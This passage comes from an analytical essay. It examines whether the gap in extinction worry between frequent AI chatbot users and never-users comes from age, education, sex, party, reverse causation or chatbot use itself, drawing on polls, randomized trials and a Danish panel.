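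These products are usually small, and no trait in these polls comes close to producing all 26 points. A trait that did would have to be something like three times as common among frequent users as among never-users (75% against 25%), and people with it would have to be 52 points more likely to be concerned than people without it.

### Age

Age has the largest effect of the four. The table combines the age mix of users and never-users in the January 2023 *Daily Survey* with the levels of concern about extinction that YouGov found in April. YouGov's article reports concern only for the youngest and oldest groups. The two middle figures are assumptions, chosen to make concern fall steadily with age and average 46% across all adults.

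| Age | Share of frequent users | Share of never-users | Extinction concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 35% | 15% | 60% |
| 30–44 | 36% | 19% | 55% (assumed) |
| 45–64 | 19% | 37% | 42% (assumed) |
| 65+ | 11% | 30% | 30% |

If use made no difference within an age group, the share of frequent users concerned about extinction would be 51.6%, the average of the last column weighted by the share of frequent users in each age group. The same calculation for never-users gives 43.4%. Age alone would therefore produce a gap of about 8 points, a little under a third of the gap YouGov found.

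The estimated gap of 8 points doesn't depend much on the assumed figures. It would be 10 points if people aged 30 to 44 were as concerned as the under-30s, and 6 if the two middle age groups were equally concerned. Changing the age mix has about the same effect. In YouGov's June 2023 poll, 61% of people 65 and over never used AI tools, compared with 26% of the under-30s, and 34% of the under-30s used them at least weekly, compared with 6% of people 65 and over. Using the ages of weekly users and never-users from that poll raises the estimate to 10 points.

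This estimate of age's contribution may also be slightly too high. If using AI raised concern, some of young people's extra concern would come from their heavier use, but the calculation counts all of it as an effect of age. Allowing for this lowers age's contribution to about 7 points. Frequent users would then be about 19 points more concerned than never-users of the same age, still well outside the margin of error of about 10 points.

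Young adults were more worried than older adults about human extinction in general, not just from AI. When YouGov asked in April about the end of the human race from any cause, 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 29% of those 65 and over. That 33-point difference is as large as the one for AI. Chatbots probably didn't cause young people's greater worry about extinction in general.

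Age can also push the gap the other way, even on a question about extinction. In June, YouGov asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose with age, from 49% of under-30s to 58% of people 65 and over. Age would make weekly users look about 2 points less worried than never-users here. Older people were also more likely to support a pause in AI development (61% against 47%), so they may favour precautions more. In April, Rethink Priorities found that fewer older people than younger people thought extinction from AI was at all likely, which fits YouGov's results on concern better than its results on priorities.

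By 2026, age had a small effect on general concern too. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 39% of those aged 30 to 49 and 37% of those 50 and over. They also found that chatbot use fell from 66% in the youngest group to 61% at 30 to 49, 42% at 50 to 64 and 23% at 65 and over. If these age groups make up 20%, 34%, 24% and 22% of adults (an assumption that reproduces the overall 49% who use chatbots), age alone would make users about 2 points more likely than non-users to expect harm. The recent polls that found users calmer would therefore probably show slightly larger gaps after adjusting for age.

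### Education and income

In the first week of April 2023, 39% of people with postgraduate degrees used AI applications at least weekly, compared with 17% of those with only a bachelor's degree and 11% of those without a degree, according to Morning Consult. People with postgraduate degrees made up 31% of weekly users but 8% of people who had not used AI in the past month.

How much that large difference contributes to the user gap depends on how much worry varies with education. If people with postgraduate degrees were 10 points more likely than others to be concerned about extinction, education would account for about 2 points of the gap. For education to explain half of the 26-point gap, they would have to be 56 points more likely.

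The evidence on education and worry is weak and inconsistent. Rethink Priorities found that people with at most a high school education were slightly more likely to say they didn't worry about AI at all. But two years later, Kennedy and colleagues found higher general concern among the least educated than among people with postgraduate degrees. Education could therefore have slightly increased the gap in worry between users and non-users in one survey and slightly reduced it in another.

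Income, which tends to rise with education, shows a clearer pattern. In YouGov's June poll, 68% of people with family incomes of at least $100,000 agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 48% of those with incomes under $50,000. The richer group was also more likely to use AI tools weekly (27% against 17%). On this question, differences in income would make weekly users look 2 or 3 points more worried than never-users.

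Much of the income difference arises because more of the poorer group were unsure (30%, compared with 13% of the richer group). Among people who gave an opinion, 78% of the richer group and 70% of the poorer group agreed, which reduces the difference from 20 points to 8.

### Sex

Men used AI more than women did, but the size of the gap varied between polls. In the *Daily Survey*, 27% of men and 19% of women used AI tools at least somewhat often. Morning Consult, which named ChatGPT and Bard in its question, found that 24% of men and 9% of women used AI applications at least weekly. Men made up 71% of the weekly users in its poll and 40% of the non-users.

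Women usually express more general concern about AI than men, and in Rethink Priorities' poll they had more negative expectations of what AI would do. Because users are mostly male, this makes them look less worried as a group than they otherwise would. If women were 10 points more likely than men to expect harm, the difference in sex makeup would make users about 3 points less likely than non-users to expect it, based on Morning Consult's figures. That is a small part of the gaps of 20 points or more that pollsters found in 2025 and 2026.

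Men and women can differ in the other direction on extinction. In June 2023, 60% of men and 50% of women told YouGov that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Because a larger share of users than non-users are men, that gap would make users look 1 to 3 points more worried, depending on the poll used for the mix of men and women. But 33% of women were unsure, compared with 21% of men. Among people with an opinion, about three-quarters of each sex agreed, so sex would add almost nothing to the difference between users and non-users.

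Rethink Priorities found that women were more sceptical than men that AI would become more intelligent than people, but more supportive of a pause. This suggests why men and women might answer the two kinds of question differently, since someone who doubts that superhuman AI is coming can still dislike what current AI is doing.

### Party

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to use AI in 2023. In the January poll, 30% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans used AI tools at least somewhat often. Morning Consult found that 25% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans used AI applications weekly. The parties' views on AI catastrophe have been less consistent.

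Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults from 9 to 15 May 2023. While 61% agreed that AI poses risks to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Among people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020, 70% agreed, compared with 60% of people who had voted for Joe Biden. (Reuters also describes the 61% as believing that AI could threaten civilisation. Either way, the claim is milder than extinction.)

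In a YouGov poll from February and March 2026, by contrast, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be concerned that a technology would end the human race. The table shows how the answers varied.

| Poll | Worried answer | Democrats or Biden voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI is the single most likely cause of human extinction | 3% | 6% |
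| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI poses risks to humanity | 60% | 70% |
| YouGov, June 2023 | Extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | 55% | 54% |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |

The difference between Democrats and Republicans in Rethink Priorities' poll is weak evidence of how much each group worries about AI, because people could choose only one cause. Democrats were far more likely to choose climate change, which left fewer of them to choose anything else.

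Based on the Reuters/Ipsos result, party differences would lower the user gap by about 2 points. Among people who voted for Biden or Trump, Biden voters were 73% of Morning Consult's weekly users and 53% of its non-users, and multiplying that 20-point difference by the Reuters/Ipsos figure of −10 points gives about −2. The same calculation for Democrats and Republicans using the 2026 result gives about +2, if Democrats were still as overrepresented among users as in 2023.

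Party therefore can't explain a large gap in either direction. Its effect is also hard to predict because it depends on which party is more worried at the time of the survey, so researchers can't use a 2023 survey to correct a 2026 one for party.

### When traits combine

Looking at one trait at a time can miss differences between smaller groups. In Morning Consult's tables, most of the party difference in AI use came from men. Democratic men were 21% of the sample but 49% of weekly users and 12% of non-users. Weekly use was 38% among Democratic men, 14% among Republican men and 11% among Democratic women.

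Suppose Democratic men were 20 points more concerned about extinction than everyone else, and nothing else affected concern. The gap in concern between users and non-users would then be about 7 points. An analyst who compared people by party alone would attribute only about 3 of those points to party, and one who compared them by sex alone would also find about 3.

With that limitation, the highest plausible estimates for April 2023 are that age explains about 10 points of the gap between frequent users and never-users, education and income 3, and sex 3. If party added another 2, the total would be 18 points, leaving a gap of 8, which is within the margin of error. But these effects overlap, since many of the young users were also men, and party probably narrowed the gap that spring. A more likely total is around 10 points, which would leave frequent users about 16 points more concerned than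 similar never-users.

### Other threats as a check

Frequent users may have been more inclined to say they were worried about anything. If so, they should also have been more concerned about threats that have nothing to do with chatbots. Epidemiologists call this comparison a negative control. They look for an effect where there shouldn't be one, and if they find it, they suspect that whatever caused it also produced their main result.

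In YouGov's poll, 70% of frequent users and 69% of never-users were worried about nuclear weapons. Concern about nuclear weapons didn't vary with age, so users being younger can't have hidden a difference between the groups. A general tendency to worry about every threat is therefore a poor explanation for the gap in concern about AI.

But never-users were less concerned than frequent users about some of the other causes on YouGov's list, which may be because of age. Young people were more concerned than older people about asteroids, alien invasion, climate change, an act of God and a global inability to have children, and each of these age differences was about as large as the one for AI. Age alone should therefore produce a gap of about 8 points between frequent users and never-users on those threats, and no gap on nuclear weapons.

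Another possibility is that frequent users were more willing to take unfamiliar dangers seriously. Most people already have an opinion about nuclear war, whereas an alien invasion or a takeover by machines takes some imagination. If so, frequent users would be more worried about AI and asteroids but not about nuclear weapons. The same open-mindedness could also have led them to try AI tools early.

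YouGov's article doesn't give the size of the gap on asteroids, which would help separate these explanations. A gap of 8 points could come from age alone, and would leave about 18 of the 26 points specific to AI. A gap of 20 points would mean that most of the difference on AI came from something that also affected views on asteroids.

An interest in AI is harder to rule out as an explanation, because it would raise concern about AI without affecting concern about any other threat. Morning Consult asked how much people had heard about artificial general intelligence, which it described as a machine's ability to do any task a human can. Half of weekly users had heard a lot about it, compared with 7% of non-users. People who follow AI closely may hear more about its dangers and be quicker to try new programs.

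Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity* reports that weekly users were more likely than adults overall to be concerned that current systems could reach this level. It suggests that they may have seen chatbots invent information or claim to be human. The difference in how much they had heard about AI would explain the result equally well. If people who had heard a lot were 15 points more likely to be concerned about extinction, as people who knew "a great deal" about AI were in YouGov's 2024 poll, that difference could account for about 6 points of a user gap (0.43 × 15).

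Adjusting for interest in AI can remove some of the effect that the analyst wants to measure. Someone may start reading about artificial general intelligence because ChatGPT impressed them, and become worried because of what they read. Using the chatbot then contributed to their worry, but comparing only people who had heard the same amount about AI would leave out that contribution. Adjusting for age doesn't have this problem, because using a chatbot doesn't affect a person's age.

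### Studies that adjust for several traits

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) used a regression to estimate the difference between users and non-users while holding several other traits constant. Its May 2024 survey covered 1,330 US adults from an opt-in pool that matched the census on age, sex, education, region and race. Respondents rated their concern about eight possible outcomes of AI from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"), and the average was 4.45.

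People who had used an AI writing tool such as ChatGPT scored 0.26 points lower than people who had not, after adjusting for sex, race, education, income, party, religiosity and three attitudes to science and regulation. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.1 to 0.4 points. The difference is clear but small, about the same size as the one between women and men, where women scored 0.27 points higher.

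Neither education nor party was clearly related to concern once the other traits were held constant, but people with more education had a more positive view of AI's benefits. Users also scored higher than non-users on other seven-point scales, by 0.86 points on support for developing AI and 0.65 points on whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Both differences are more than twice as large as the difference in concern.

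This is useful evidence that users' calmer attitudes don't come only from differences in sex, party and education. But the published regressions don't adjust for age, although the survey recorded it. Older people were more concerned in general than younger people in 2024, so some of the 0.26 points may come from users being younger. The adjustments for attitudes could instead understate how much ChatGPT reassured people. If using it made them more willing to let technology companies innovate freely, holding that attitude constant would hide part of the reassurance.

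The eight outcomes also had little to do with catastrophe. They included election deepfakes, telephone scams, robot carers and a robot kitten that teaches children to read. The closest was the possibility that robots could become conscious, which someone could worry about without expecting robots to kill anyone. Palm and colleagues therefore report an adjusted gap in general concern, not in concern about extinction.

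A study from Serbia comes closer to measuring worry about catastrophe, but it does not measure chatbot use. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* (Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people about their personalities, politics, knowledge of AI and attitudes to ChatGPT. One scale measured how far they saw ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. The main analysis covered 472 adults with an average age of 25, of whom 72% were women.

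Negative attitudes to AI in general were by far the strongest predictor of seeing ChatGPT as a danger. Among both men and women, people whose attitudes were one standard deviation more negative rated ChatGPT about half a standard deviation higher on danger. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread around the average.) Knowledge of AI, tested with four factual questions, had no significant direct relationship with seeing ChatGPT as a danger.

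Women with more positive attitudes to AI saw slightly more danger, when negative attitudes were held constant. The relationship was weak (0.12 standard deviations), but it fits the idea that people can expect great benefits from AI and still fear it. More extraverted women saw less danger in ChatGPT, and women with more authoritarian views saw more.

Jovančević and colleagues describe these results as exploratory. Their first statistical model fitted the data badly, and they changed it after seeing the results. Some of the personality scales were also unreliable. The sample came from students' contacts and social media, so the results might not apply to American adults in any case. The study gives good reasons to measure more traits, but it provides no estimate of how much they contribute to the gap between chatbot users and non-users.

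### Whether worry affected who used chatbots

A regression can't rule out reverse causation, which here would mean that a calm attitude to AI leads people to use chatbots. Palm and colleagues' results fit both this explanation and the idea that use calms people, and both could be true. Someone with a good opinion of AI may try ChatGPT, find it useful, and come to think even better of AI.

If a few worried people avoid AI, users can look less worried than non-users even though AI has changed nobody's opinion. Suppose that 46% of adults are concerned about extinction, 23% would often use AI, and 32% would never use it, with no relationship between use and concern. Then suppose that one in five of the concerned people who would have been frequent users, or about 2% of all adults, refuse to use AI at all. Concern falls to about 41% among frequent users and rises to 49% among never-users, a gap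 of 8 or 9 points.

Avoidance would help explain why users were less worried in recent polls, but it makes the April 2023 result harder to explain. If worried people were avoiding AI tools that spring, their absence would have narrowed the 26-point gap, so something else must have produced an even larger one.

Worry could also have encouraged use. Someone who read about the pause letter might have tried ChatGPT to see what the concern was about. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If we again start with 46% of people concerned and 23% using chatbots frequently, concern among frequent users would reach 63% only if worry led about three in ten of the concerned people who weren't already frequent users to become frequent users. That would have increased the number of frequent users by almost half, and YouGov's polls from January and June show no sign of such an increase.

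Asking non-users why they don't use chatbots is a more direct way to check whether worried people avoid them. When Gottfried and colleagues asked in February 2026, lack of interest was the most common reason, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy. People who distrust AI with their personal information may also be more likely to expect it to harm society, which would make users look less worried by comparison.

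The survey did not list fear of catastrophe among its five reasons for not using chatbots, so it can't show how many people avoid them because they think AI threatens humanity. Someone with that fear might well have chosen "not interested".

However, someone can worry about the privacy and accuracy of today's chatbots without believing that AI will end the human race. The reasons non-users gave are therefore better evidence of reverse causation in the polls on general concern than in the polls on extinction. A pollster could find out more by adding "I think AI is dangerous to humanity" to the list of reasons, and by asking people who have stopped using chatbots the same question.

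## What happened when people were given a chatbot or followed over time

*Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) used an August 2024 survey to compare users of generative AI with non-users of the same age, sex, race, education, income, region and political ideology. Users' odds of giving a more negative answer about AI's impact were about 42% lower. Unlike Palm and colleagues' regressions, this comparison adjusts for age. But it still can't show whether using AI made people optimistic or optimistic people were quicker to take it up, as the paper acknowledges.

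Experiments can distinguish between these explanations because the researchers decide who uses a chatbot. Three teams ran such trials between April and July 2023. In the largest, people who had just used ChatGPT were 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity. The two smaller trials found no clear change in broader fears about AI, but they could have missed an effect of that size.

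### Why random assignment removes confounders

In the polls of early 2023, users were more likely than non-users to be men, which could distort the difference in worry between the two groups. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT or not. Men made up 67% of the group told to use it and 68% of the group told not to, and 79% of each group had a degree. Even if men and women differed by 20 points in worry, the 1-point difference in the share of men would shift the result by only 0.2 points.

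The same reasoning applies to traits that nobody measured, such as an interest in technology. A coin toss doesn't depend on them, so they differ between the groups only by chance. If half of the 1,041 people in this trial were technology enthusiasts, the share of enthusiasts would differ between the groups by more than 6 points only one time in 20. If enthusiasts were 20 points less worried than everyone else, a 6-point imbalance would shift the result by 1.2 points. The margin of error already allows for such chance differences, so the researchers don't need to know which traits matter.

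Random assignment also addresses reverse causation, since people who dislike AI are as likely as anyone else to be put in the chatbot group. They can still drop out or ignore the instructions, which would reintroduce some self-selection. Haslberger and colleagues report that their results held up when they excluded people who hadn't followed the instructions.

### The British trial

In spring 2023, YouGov asked 34,211 people whether they had a ChatGPT account, and 5,350 of them (about 16%) did. Haslberger and colleagues had no way to build ChatGPT into the survey itself, so they drew their 1,041 working-age adults from this group. Only 30% of these people used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 23% said they never used it.

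In late July, the researchers gave everyone three tasks: improving a rude, badly spelled email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts on universal basic income were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They told 504 people to use ChatGPT and 537 not to, then asked both groups about AI. The whole survey typically took 28 minutes.

| Statement | Told not to use ChatGPT | Told to use ChatGPT | Treatment effect |
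|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 |
| AI or other technology is likely to replace my job within five years | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 |

The margins of error are 5 or 6 points, so only the effect on job fears could easily be due to chance. The first statement measures worry about catastrophe, though of a milder kind than extinction. The effect on it is probably between 4 and 16 points, and a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in a thousand. Adjusting for the ten outcomes that Haslberger and colleagues tested raises that to about one in a hundred. They had also recorded beforehand that they expected ChatGPT to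 make attitudes more negative, so wishful analysis probably doesn't explain the result.

The effect on the threat statement hardly depended on who was in the sample. It was −11.5 points after adjusting for age, sex, education and income, −10.0 after excluding weekly users, about −10 among men and about −11 among women. Professionals and managers, who were less worried to begin with, moved by 6 points and everyone else by 16, but that difference could be due to chance.

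These figures also imply a small gap between weekly users and everyone else on the statement about a threat to humanity. In the group that did without ChatGPT, 51% of people who were not weekly users agreed with it. For the whole group to average 48.8%, about 43% of weekly users must have agreed, which is about 8 points lower. Three months earlier, YouGov's American poll had found frequent users 26 points more worried about extinction. The margin of error on the British gap is about 9 points, so it may not be real, but the result would be very hard to reconcile with a 26-point gap in the other direction among these account holders.

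### Other explanations for the British result

Some people in the ChatGPT group may have let the chatbot answer the survey for them. The survey ended with an open question about AI and jobs, and ChatGPT probably wrote the answers that 37 people in that group submitted. Few people would consult a chatbot before ticking a box. But even if all 37 had also used ChatGPT to answer the question about the threat to humanity, and every answer had been to disagree, at least 6 points of the effect would remain. About 49% of the 37 would otherwise have agreed, so the group's figure would have dropped by 3.6 points (37/504 × 48.8%).

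It is also unclear which group's views changed. The comparison group did the same demanding tasks, with a bonus for the best 10% of each group, but was told not to use a tool its members had accounts for. That could have made a few of them more negative about AI. An early version of the trial included a third group that was told nothing about AI, but the researchers dropped it because its answers were poorer and many of its members used ChatGPT anyway.

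The ChatGPT group also placed itself further to the left politically, by 0.33 points on a 0 to 10 scale. Half an hour with a chatbot probably didn't change anyone's political convictions. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who had just voiced support for left-wing policies placed themselves further left to be consistent. The ChatGPT group may also have been slightly more left-wing from the start, by chance. The trial didn't measure attitudes before the tasks, so we can't distinguish between these explanations. If taking a survey can shift people's answers about something as stable as political orientation, some of the change in their answers about the threat to humanity may have been just as superficial.

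The answers to the open question suggest the change was modest. People who had used ChatGPT wrote slightly more about the limits of current AI and slightly less about job losses, by about 1.5 percentage points in each case. They wrote as much as the others about ethics and safety, and the overall tone of the two groups' answers was the same. But the question was about the labour market, so people had little reason to bring up threats to humanity.

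### The two smaller trials

The survey questions in the American trial came closest to addressing an AI takeover. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University ran the trial for *P(doom) versus AI optimism* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI brings disaster). Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that they recruited 402 US residents online in June 2023. They randomly assigned some to spend at least ten minutes with ChatGPT or one of two companion chatbots, Replika and Anima, before answering the survey. The rest answered it without using a chatbot first.

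Participants rated statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and most disagreed. *P(doom) Versus AI Optimism*, a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, reports an average score of 3.40 for such worries on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is the highest. It also reports that chatting made no significant difference to overall attitudes, except that people who had just talked to a chatbot were less interested in talking to another.

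Opposite reactions to different chatbots could cancel out in the average. Replika and Anima imitate a friend or partner, which some people find unsettling, while ChatGPT behaves more like an assistant, so the companions might have alarmed people while ChatGPT reassured them. If the groups were equal in size, only about 67 people used each chatbot, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

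The third trial is the best test of how a first conversation with a chatbot affects people's views. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues ran it in April 2023, when many people had little or no experience of chatbots, and reported it in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (2025). Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and the others had none. The conversation made people less afraid of the chatbot itself and more realistic about what it could do. It also reduced their fear of AI in familiar, concrete uses such as medicine, but not measurably in more abstract or speculative areas. Their hopes for what AI could do for society stayed the same.

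The trial found a significant drop in fear of medical AI but not in fear of AI in speculative areas, which include catastrophe. That difference in significance doesn't establish that the effects themselves differ, so it doesn't show that the reassurance fails to extend to catastrophe. Fear in speculative areas may have fallen only a little less than fear of medical AI, but just too little for the trial to detect.

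### How large an effect each trial could have missed

Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is exactly that size, the estimate will fall below the threshold in half of all trials. A test is usually considered reliable if it would detect the effect in four trials out of five, which requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors (1.96 plus 0.84).

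When about half of people agree with a statement and the two groups are the same size, the standard error of a treatment effect is 1/√*N*, where *N* is the total sample size. For the British trial this is 1/√1,041, or 3.1 points, and 2.8 × 3.1 is about 9 points. The table applies the same calculation to the other two trials, assuming equal groups. The last column is for comparing average ratings instead of the share who agree.

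| Trial | People | Smallest change in the share who agree | Smallest change in the average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haslberger and colleagues | 1,041 | 9 points | 0.17 standard deviations |
| *P(doom) versus AI optimism* | 402 | 14 points | 0.28 standard deviations |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 220 | 19 points | 0.38 standard deviations |

Average ratings are more sensitive because they also change when people move from "strongly agree" to "agree". If ratings follow a bell curve, the British fall from 48.8% to 38.6% corresponds to about 0.26 standard deviations. An effect of that size would have had about a 74% chance of reaching significance in the American trial, but only 49% in the trial by Schmidt and colleagues. The results of these two trials therefore don't contradict the British one.

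The smaller trials count against very large effects. YouGov's figures in April 2023 were 37% for never-users and 63% for frequent users, a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations. If a first conversation had raised broad fears of AI by that much, both trials would almost certainly have detected it. Supporters of the first view would have to argue that the effect takes longer to develop, or that it applies almost only to fear of extinction.

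The British estimate may be too large. If the true effect were a 5-point reduction, a trial of that size would find a statistically significant reduction only about a third of the time, and the estimate in those cases would be at least 6 points, because smaller reductions would not be significant. Detecting a 5-point effect reliably takes about 3,100 people, three times as many as the largest of these trials had.

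### Whether it matters what people do with the chatbot

In *Use matters*, Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025) had different groups use ChatGPT in different ways during three 20-minute laboratory sessions. Using ChatGPT made people more accepting of AI, most of all when the researchers guided them to explore it without a practical goal. This kind of exploration also encouraged solutionism (the belief that technology can solve all major problems) and uncritical beliefs about what AI will be able to do.

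On the first view, chatbots raise worry by making more capable machines easier to imagine. Flaßhoff and colleagues found something like the first half of this, as people came away expecting more of AI, but they also became more accepting of it. The result shows that people can expect more of AI without becoming more hostile to it. It doesn't rule out a rise in worry about catastrophe, because people can expect great benefits from AI and still fear extinction.

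In a 2023 experiment, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs and let half of them use ChatGPT. Worry and excitement about automation both rose temporarily among those who used it. A survey question about whether AI was good or bad on balance could have missed the rise in worry.

In the British trial, by contrast, fear of losing one's job did not increase. This may be because the professionals saw ChatGPT do their own work, while the British participants were given general tasks. The professionals' worry was about jobs, and it could rise while fear for humanity fell.

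### What half an hour in 2023 can show

In the three main trials, people answered questions right after using a chatbot, when a pleasant experience was fresh in their minds. Some may also have felt that the researchers wanted them to say something nice about it. Questioning the same people again a month later could have shown whether the effect lasted.

There is one hint in the British figures that the drop in worry may not have lasted. If each session left people permanently less worried, weekly users should have had less worry left to lose, and one more session should have affected them less than it affected other people. But excluding weekly users barely changed the effect, which implies that they moved by about 11 points. Perhaps each session reassures people only temporarily. However, the margin of error for weekly users alone is at least 11 points, so they may have moved much less.

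The effect can't keep building at the same rate either. Someone who uses a chatbot for ten minutes a day spends about 60 hours a year with it, roughly 130 times the length of the British survey. About three in ten of the heavy users in the 2025 and 2026 polls still gave worried answers, whereas if every half-hour removed another 10 points, nobody would see AI as a threat after five sessions. The effect must eventually level off, fade or reverse, but we can't tell which from a single session.

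Another limitation is that the participants had ChatGPT accounts. In spring 2023, account holders were the sixth of the population most willing to try ChatGPT. People who avoided it because they feared AI were largely missing from the sample, and they might have reacted differently to being told to use it. The first view also predicts that worry rises most at first contact, and most account holders were already past that point. Haslberger and colleagues argue that this made their estimates conservative, since any "wow" effect would be stronger among complete novices. But that effect could as easily raise worry as lower it. About 240 people in their sample said they never used ChatGPT, too few to detect an effect smaller than about 18 points.

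The tasks probably favoured the chatbot. Haslberger and colleagues chose them to showcase what generative AI can do, and the vast majority of those who used ChatGPT rated it as useful. The tasks didn't require anyone to watch it invent a source, manipulate someone or act on its own. A trial that showed people this behaviour might produce the opposite result, even though they would also be using a chatbot.

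The models of 2023 were also much weaker than those people use now. The answers about limitations and the more realistic views of Schmidt and colleagues' participants suggest that people felt reassured because they saw ChatGPT's limits. If so, a better model could reassure them less, but it could reassure them more if what reassured them was ChatGPT's helpfulness. Randomly assigning people to a weaker or a stronger model would test this directly, but these trials compared a chatbot with no chatbot.

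### Trials that lasted days or weeks

The longer trials mostly studied companionship, so they are better evidence of how people relate to chatbots than of whether people fear AI. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), 52 university participants in Singapore spent one week chatting with ChatGPT as a friend for five minutes a day, Monday to Friday, and another week writing a journal, in random order. Their general attitudes to AI were no different after the week of chatting, but they saw AI as more lifelike, scoring it 3.28 after chatting and 3.00 after journaling.

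Having each person both chat and journal makes a small trial more precise, but it can hide a lasting effect. If chatting had permanently changed attitudes, the 27 of 52 people who chatted first would have shown the change in both surveys, including the one after their week of journaling. Only the other 25 could have shown a difference between surveys, so a permanent effect would have looked about half its true size. A sample of 52 can reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so a permanent effect would have had to be about 0.8 to be reliably detected. The trial is much better at ruling out a large effect that fades within a week.

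*Attitudes towards AI counseling* reports another small experiment, in which people chatted about their problems. One group of 55 were told they were talking to an AI, and another group of 55 were told it was a human. Average scores for positive and negative attitudes to AI changed by no more than 0.12 points in either group. But the experiment had no group that didn't chat, so anything else that affected attitudes during the session could have masked an effect.

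*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) could provide the most evidence about sustained use of any trial. It randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The 155 who finished kept to the schedule almost every day, so those in the Replika group spent more than three hours with the chatbot in total. All four surveys during the trial included a scale of attitudes to AI, part of which covered its harm to society.

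Guingrich and Graziano compared the two groups on loneliness, social health and relationships, but did not report how the groups' attitudes to AI compared. Their data are public, so another researcher could make that comparison. With about 78 people in each group, the final survey alone could reliably detect a difference of 0.45 standard deviations or more. Adjusting for people's attitudes on the first day would lower that threshold to about 0.32 if the two sets of answers were strongly correlated (0.7). Even then, the trial might miss an effect as large as the British one.

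It also shows how hard it would be to run such an experiment for months. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 people from the chatbot group who answered a follow-up had kept using Replika for a while, and only 6 were still using it. Of the 65 from the other group, 40 had kept playing word games. People who use a chatbot for years are more like those 6 than the other 59. A trial measures the average effect on everyone assigned a chatbot, and the effect on people who like chatbots enough to keep using them may be quite different.

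Other long studies lacked a suitable comparison or asked about something else. Guingrich and Graziano describe a four-week study of 981 people in which every group used ChatGPT, so there was no group without it for comparison. They also describe a three-week study in which people's attraction to a social chatbot called Mitsuku declined over seven conversations. Reassurance that depends on liking a chatbot might fade as quickly. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed up with people a month after a single exposure to a chatbot, but asked about matters such as whether AI can feel emotions or is aware of its own existence. Answers to those questions don't show whether someone expects AI to be harmless or deadly.

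### The Danish panel

A Danish panel covers a much longer period than any of the trials. Researchers asked 5,899 people whether AI in health care would bring more benefits or more risks, first in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and again in 2024. By the second survey, 1,195 of them (20%) had used ChatGPT. The researchers used national registers to adjust for differences between users and non-users.

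At the start, 40% of the panel expected more benefits than risks, 18% expected them to balance out, 3% expected more risks, and the rest, more than a third, weren't sure. Among those who weren't sure, people who went on to use ChatGPT had 3.2 times higher odds than non-users of coming to expect more benefits. For example, if 40% of non-users had made this change, the figure for users would be 68%. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.3 to 4.4, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference.

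Among people who already had an opinion, ChatGPT users were also less likely than non-users to become unsure. Among those who had expected more benefits, users' odds of becoming unsure were about a third of non-users' odds. This fits the idea that using a chatbot replaces "not sure" with a definite view.

The first survey took place before ChatGPT existed, so using it can't have influenced those answers, which is an advantage over a single poll. But the panel recorded ChatGPT use only in the second survey, so it can't show whether people tried the chatbot before or after they changed their minds. Someone who was unsure in 2022 might have read about an AI that detects tumours, become enthusiastic, and then opened an account. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits would not rule this out.

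The panel provides even less evidence about people who were already worried. Only 196 of the 5,899 people in it expected more risks than benefits in 2022. If they took up ChatGPT at the same rate as everyone else, about 40 of them became users, which is far too few to show whether using it makes worried people less worried.

The result is hard to apply to catastrophe mainly because the question was about AI in health care. The risks there include wrong diagnoses and leaked records, and someone who thinks AI reads X-rays well can still fear an AI that is smarter than humanity. Medicine is also an area where Annenberg's heavy users were especially positive, and where a short chat reduced fear in the trial by Schmidt and colleagues. The Danish users could therefore have become much more hopeful about AI in hospitals while worrying about extinction as much as before.
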